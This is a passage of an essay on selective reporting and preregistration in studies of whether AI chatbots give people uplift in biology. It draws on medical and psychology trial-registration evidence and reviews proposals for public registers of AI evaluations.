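| Drops an outcome | Yes, if it lists every outcome | Only if the team releases that column | Yes, once opened |
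| Switches outcomes | Yes | No | Yes, once opened |
| Chooses an analysis | Yes, if the plan is specific | Partly, because readers can try other analyses | Yes, once opened |
| Chooses the timing | Yes, if it fixes the sample size, end date and model version | Rarely | Yes, once opened |
| Doesn't publish | Yes, if the entry is public from the start | No | Only if the hash is on a public list and somebody asks about it |

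Participant-level scores are excellent for testing a published analysis, but readers can't see the scores for an outcome that the team deleted from the data. A cryptographic commitment helps only if the team made just one and has to reveal what it contains.

The choice of when to stop a study gets less attention than the other choices. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, so the gap between the groups could depend on the day the team stops counting. Stopping halfway also lowers the chance of detecting a real effect, for example from 36% to about 23%. If AI makes no difference, a team that tests for uplift both halfway and at the end raises its chance of wrongly finding uplift from 5% to about 8%.

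### Who wants which result

A campaigner who wants to show that AI is dangerous needs one significant result. If AI makes no difference and the study has five independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

A developer that wants to show its model is safe needs a study that finds no significant uplift, which is much easier to arrange. Active Site's trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a study with that power would miss an effect of that size 64% of the time. If the developer runs two such studies and publishes only those that suit it, it has an 87% chance of having at least one to publish (1 − 0.36²). Both studies would miss the effect 41% of the time (0.64²), and the developer could then truthfully announce that two independent trials found no significant uplift. With five independent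 outcomes at the same power, the chance that at least one is non-significant is 99.4% (1 − 0.36⁵).

Outcomes in a real study overlap, so these figures exaggerate how much choice a team gets from measuring several things. The imbalance is still real, because a team can select a false alarm only if one occurs by chance, whereas a small study of a modest effect will usually produce a null result without any selection.

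Stricter statistical thresholds protect against only one of these motives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. This would cut the campaigner's chance of a false positive from 23% to about 2.5%, but it would also cut the power of the other study from 36% to about 10%, which helps a developer who wants a null result. The guidelines also emphasise effect sizes with confidence intervals, which protect against both motives, since a wide interval shows readers that a null result proves little.

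### Outcome switching in medicine

Medicine has required trial registration for long enough to show what it prevents. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether leading journals publish the outcomes that researchers had planned to report. They examined all 67 trials published in five prominent medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. If a paper openly declared a change, they counted it as correct reporting.

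They found that:

- 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes appeared as primary outcomes;
- 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether;
- 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes appeared;
- the papers contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers hadn't declared as new, more than five per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the five journals about the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies. All five had endorsed the reporting guidelines that these papers broke. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of them rejected every letter they received.

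These discrepancies don't prove that anyone was hiding a bad result. Some were probably careless mistakes, and Goldacre and colleagues deliberately made no judgement about motives. But they cite an earlier review in which switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials examined.

Most of this applies to uplift studies. A registry entry works only if somebody compares it with the paper. Active Site made that fairly easy by declaring its four changes, which would count as correct reporting under COMPare's rule. The field's small size also makes it easier to check. Checking a trial took one to seven hours, and at seven hours each, one person could check all 16 studies covered by Paskov and colleagues' interviews in about three working weeks.

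Private sponsorship makes selective reporting harder to detect. Laws in many countries require researchers to register clinical trials, so COMPare's team nearly always had a registered plan to compare with the published results. A company that runs an uplift study has no such duty. It can also publish the result in its own model report, where critics can't publish letters pointing out discrepancies.

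### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

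Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If all 25 teams had been free to choose their main result afterwards, almost half might have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Their tables also show that 12 of the 25 later trials began in 1996 or earlier, before the 1997 law that created the registry. Those teams must have registered partway through, so registration could have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end but not from adjusting them before they registered.

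Heart researchers mostly hoped for a benefit, so tighter rules produced more null results. If AI developers mostly hope for null results, registration could instead produce more findings of uplift. A rising share of studies that find uplift might then reflect more honest reporting as well as more capable models.

The study's method can't be applied to uplift studies either. Kaplan and Irvin could look for missing trials because a public funder keeps a list of its grants, and they report that 88% of the trials had been published. Nobody has a list of the uplift studies that companies have run. There are also too few uplift studies for a before-and-after comparison, and a handful of missing ones can change the share that found uplift. Paskov and colleagues learned of 16 studies, three of which the researchers running them didn't expect to publish. Suppose six of the other 13 (46%) found uplift.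 The share among all 16 could then be anywhere from 38% (6 of 16) to 56% (9 of 16).

### Registered reports and unpublished trials

Registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish before anyone collects data, are designed to prevent unpublished studies as well as switched outcomes. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

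Selective reporting is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose the registered report format for ideas they already doubt. *Registered reports* partly avoids this problem with a smaller comparison, covering 60 papers from parapsychology, a field that studies extrasensory perception. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of 232 statistical tests were significant, compared with 8.4% of 131 tests in the registered reports. If extrasensory perception doesn't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The interval for the registered reports (4.0% to 16.8%) includes 5%, but the interval for the ordinary papers (21.5% to 36.4%) is well above it.

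Ordinary preregistration seems to make less difference. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons in psychology. In one, 64% of results were positive with preregistration and 79% without it. In the other, the shares were 48% and 66%. Both preregistered groups included some registered reports, so preregistration alone may do even less than these figures suggest. A researcher with an ordinary preregistration can still leave a disappointing study unpublished.

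Unpublished studies can badly distort the record even when every published study is accurate. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, researchers published 98% of positive antidepressant trials but only 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if 50 out of 100 trials were positive, readers would see 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones. About two thirds of the published trials would favour the drug, compared with half of all the trials conducted.

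Uplift studies of commercial models could have the opposite bias, with null results made public more often. A commitment to publish regardless of the result would correct a bias in either direction, so registered reports are probably more useful to this field than the psychology percentages suggest. *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that more than 300 journals now offer the format, but developers can release a model without publishing in a journal.

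### When the finding decides how much to publish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers recommends a form of selective reporting for dangerous biology, although teams should generally avoid the practice. Under this results-dependent disclosure, the amount of detail a developer publishes depends on what it finds. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may publish little beyond a risk level, while some experts want more detail than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks one.

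There is a strong case for applying the rule to transcripts, which are more dangerous if the chatbot helped. The Forum also warns that safety research may unexpectedly uncover exploitable weaknesses, which a developer needs time to fix.

But if teams publish reassuring numbers and withhold alarming ones, the public record will be biased even when every report is accurate. Suppose a chatbot truly adds 6 points, and many teams repeat the invented study. The standard error is 4 points, so a result is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 4 = 7.84. Chance alone would divide the studies like this:

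| Result | Share of studies | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 68% | 3.9 points |
| Significant uplift | 32% | 10.4 points |
| All studies | 100% | 6 points |

If teams release their numbers only when they find no significant uplift, the published estimates average 3.9 points, about a third below the true value. All of the teams tested the same chatbot, and none of them reported anything false.

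The Forum's version is milder than this because the public would still learn that some studies led to a high risk rating, so readers would know that worse results exist. But they wouldn't know whether "high" meant 8 points or 20, and they couldn't average a risk level with a set of scores.

If a team withholds its numbers only when the result is alarming, anyone who knows this rule can tell what missing numbers mean. A malicious reader then learns which model is worth trying, while a government adviser still doesn't know how much the model helps. The rule protects secrets best when it covers material that a team would withhold whatever the result, such as rubrics.

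Delaying publication is safer than withholding scores forever, but it can temporarily create the same bias. If a developer publishes reassuring scores on release day and alarming ones a year later, it may have already replaced the model by the time the alarming scores come out.

### Studies that people announced

Few announced biological evaluations are easy to trace from plan to result, and in one partnership the plan itself seems to have changed. On 10 July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it would develop evaluations of AI in working laboratories with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Los Alamos announcement described a test in which experts would perform and troubleshoot a safe procedure with the help of GPT-4o, to quantify the uplift in task completion and accuracy. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) instead described a first experiment with someone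 who might not be skilled in molecular biology.

The study that appeared in December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was the pilot with ten novices and a newer model, o1. The team also rejected statistical tests for uplift, arguing that regulators weren't facing a single yes-or-no decision and would learn more from a detailed description of how people used the AI.

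That is a sensible approach to a ten-person pilot. However, the team reached this view after running volunteers through the procedure, and readers can't tell whether it would have reached the same view if the ChatGPT group had done clearly better. The argument also applies less well to developers, who have to decide whether to release a model. Los Alamos National Laboratory later wrote in a summary that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". Many readers will take this as evidence of uplift, but the study was too small to provide it.

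The partners don't seem to have published any results for experts. They may have changed the design, or the test of experts may be a separate study that is unfinished, abandoned or confidential. None of these would be improper. Readers could tell which is true from a public register entry with a status line.

In its account of Llama 4's safety testing, which appears in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* listing, Meta says it assessed whether the model could meaningfully help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Meta gives no result for these tests, not even an overall risk level. It also doesn't say whether they included an uplift study, so there may be no unreported trial. But Meta released the model's weights for anyone to download, and a sentence on what the tests found would have helped people judge the risk.

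### Proposals to register evaluations

Several groups have recently proposed registration for AI evaluations, though mostly for tests without human participants. *PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-phase procedure in which evaluators file their goals, methods and analysis plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, then file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Its six worked examples include red-teaming and face recognition but no uplift study.

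*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether evaluators published a plan before they built the test, including their criteria for choosing and excluding tasks. Registering this early would expose a kind of selection that most plans miss, in which a developer tries 30 tasks, keeps the 10 on which the chatbot helps least, and only then registers the study. A study with hazardous tasks could publish criteria such as "tasks on which fewer than 20% of novices succeed without AI" without naming the tasks.

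Other proposals deal with how results are interpreted. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues asks developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit on this item, they must also say whether they had registered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators register their decision criteria before anyone decides whether to release the model. It also recommends independent evaluators, on the grounds that no reform of methods can remove a developer's conflict of interest.

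*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need registration more than expensive ones, because researchers can keep rerunning them until one gives the result they want. It was responding to Horton and colleagues, who saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. An uplift study with 100 students is too expensive to rerun casually, but a team can easily rerun an AI grader on the same answers many times, so it should register the grader's model, instructions and number of runs. The paper also points out that a plan can fix measures and decision thresholds without any significance test, so even a descriptive study like the Los Alamos pilot could register a plan.

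### Repairing the record

A public register of all biological uplift studies would be the most useful repair, because the other methods can't reveal a study that nobody has mentioned. Each entry could contain:

- a study number, the sponsor and the date of registration;
- the broad field, such as "biology", and the planned number of participants;
- a hash of the full plan;
- the date by which the team will publish results;
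- the current status: recruiting, finished, abandoned or withheld.

*AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes a different register, kept by governments, that would list advanced models before their release. The two registers could use the same identifier for each model, so that anyone looking up a model could find the studies of it.

A register may also create hazards. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that a novice could find dangerous research directions by looking for gaps in an otherwise complete list. It adds that a team's silence after registering a study may reveal too much. Its author was doubtful about a registry overall, partly because many researchers would have to cooperate. Broad labels largely solve the problem of gaps, since a label such as "biology, 100 participants" doesn't identify a specific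 research direction.

Fixing the problem of unreported studies also requires a minimum set of results that every team releases whatever it finds. It could consist of the number of people in each group, the average scores, the interval for the primary outcome, the level of agreement between graders and any changes to the plan. If every team publishes these on the date in its register entry, nobody can infer a study's results from whether they were published. A developer with a vulnerability to fix could ask for more time, but before seeing the scores it would have to commit to the same deadline for favorable results.

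Teams should also give a reason for each redaction. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list every safety claim, say who can see the evidence for it, and justify any secrecy in writing, and reviewers could challenge the justification. If authors couldn't show the evidence even to a confidential panel, the claim could appear as background but couldn't support a statement that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

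This rule gives developers a useful incentive to disclose, because a developer that keeps everything secret gives up the right to call its model safe on that basis. It also covers any paper that reports a test of biological uplift, whatever the main result. But the proposed pilot would give confidential review to at most five papers a year, and developers can avoid the conference by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be true for research papers, but companies already publish most of their biological test results in model reports.

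Even independent evaluators have some discretion over which studies they publish. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results and discloses its funders, which removes one motive for selective reporting. But it publishes its own reports when it considers public disclosure appropriate, so readers need a list of all its assessments to know how many it has kept private.

Medical journals got researchers to register their trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones. Regulators could likewise refuse to accept an unregistered uplift study as evidence that an AI model is safe. A developer could still run a secret pilot and register only the version it expects to go well. But uplift studies need human participants, and many need approval from an ethics committee. If committees asked for a register number before approving a study, a private trial would be much harder to hide than a private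 benchmark.
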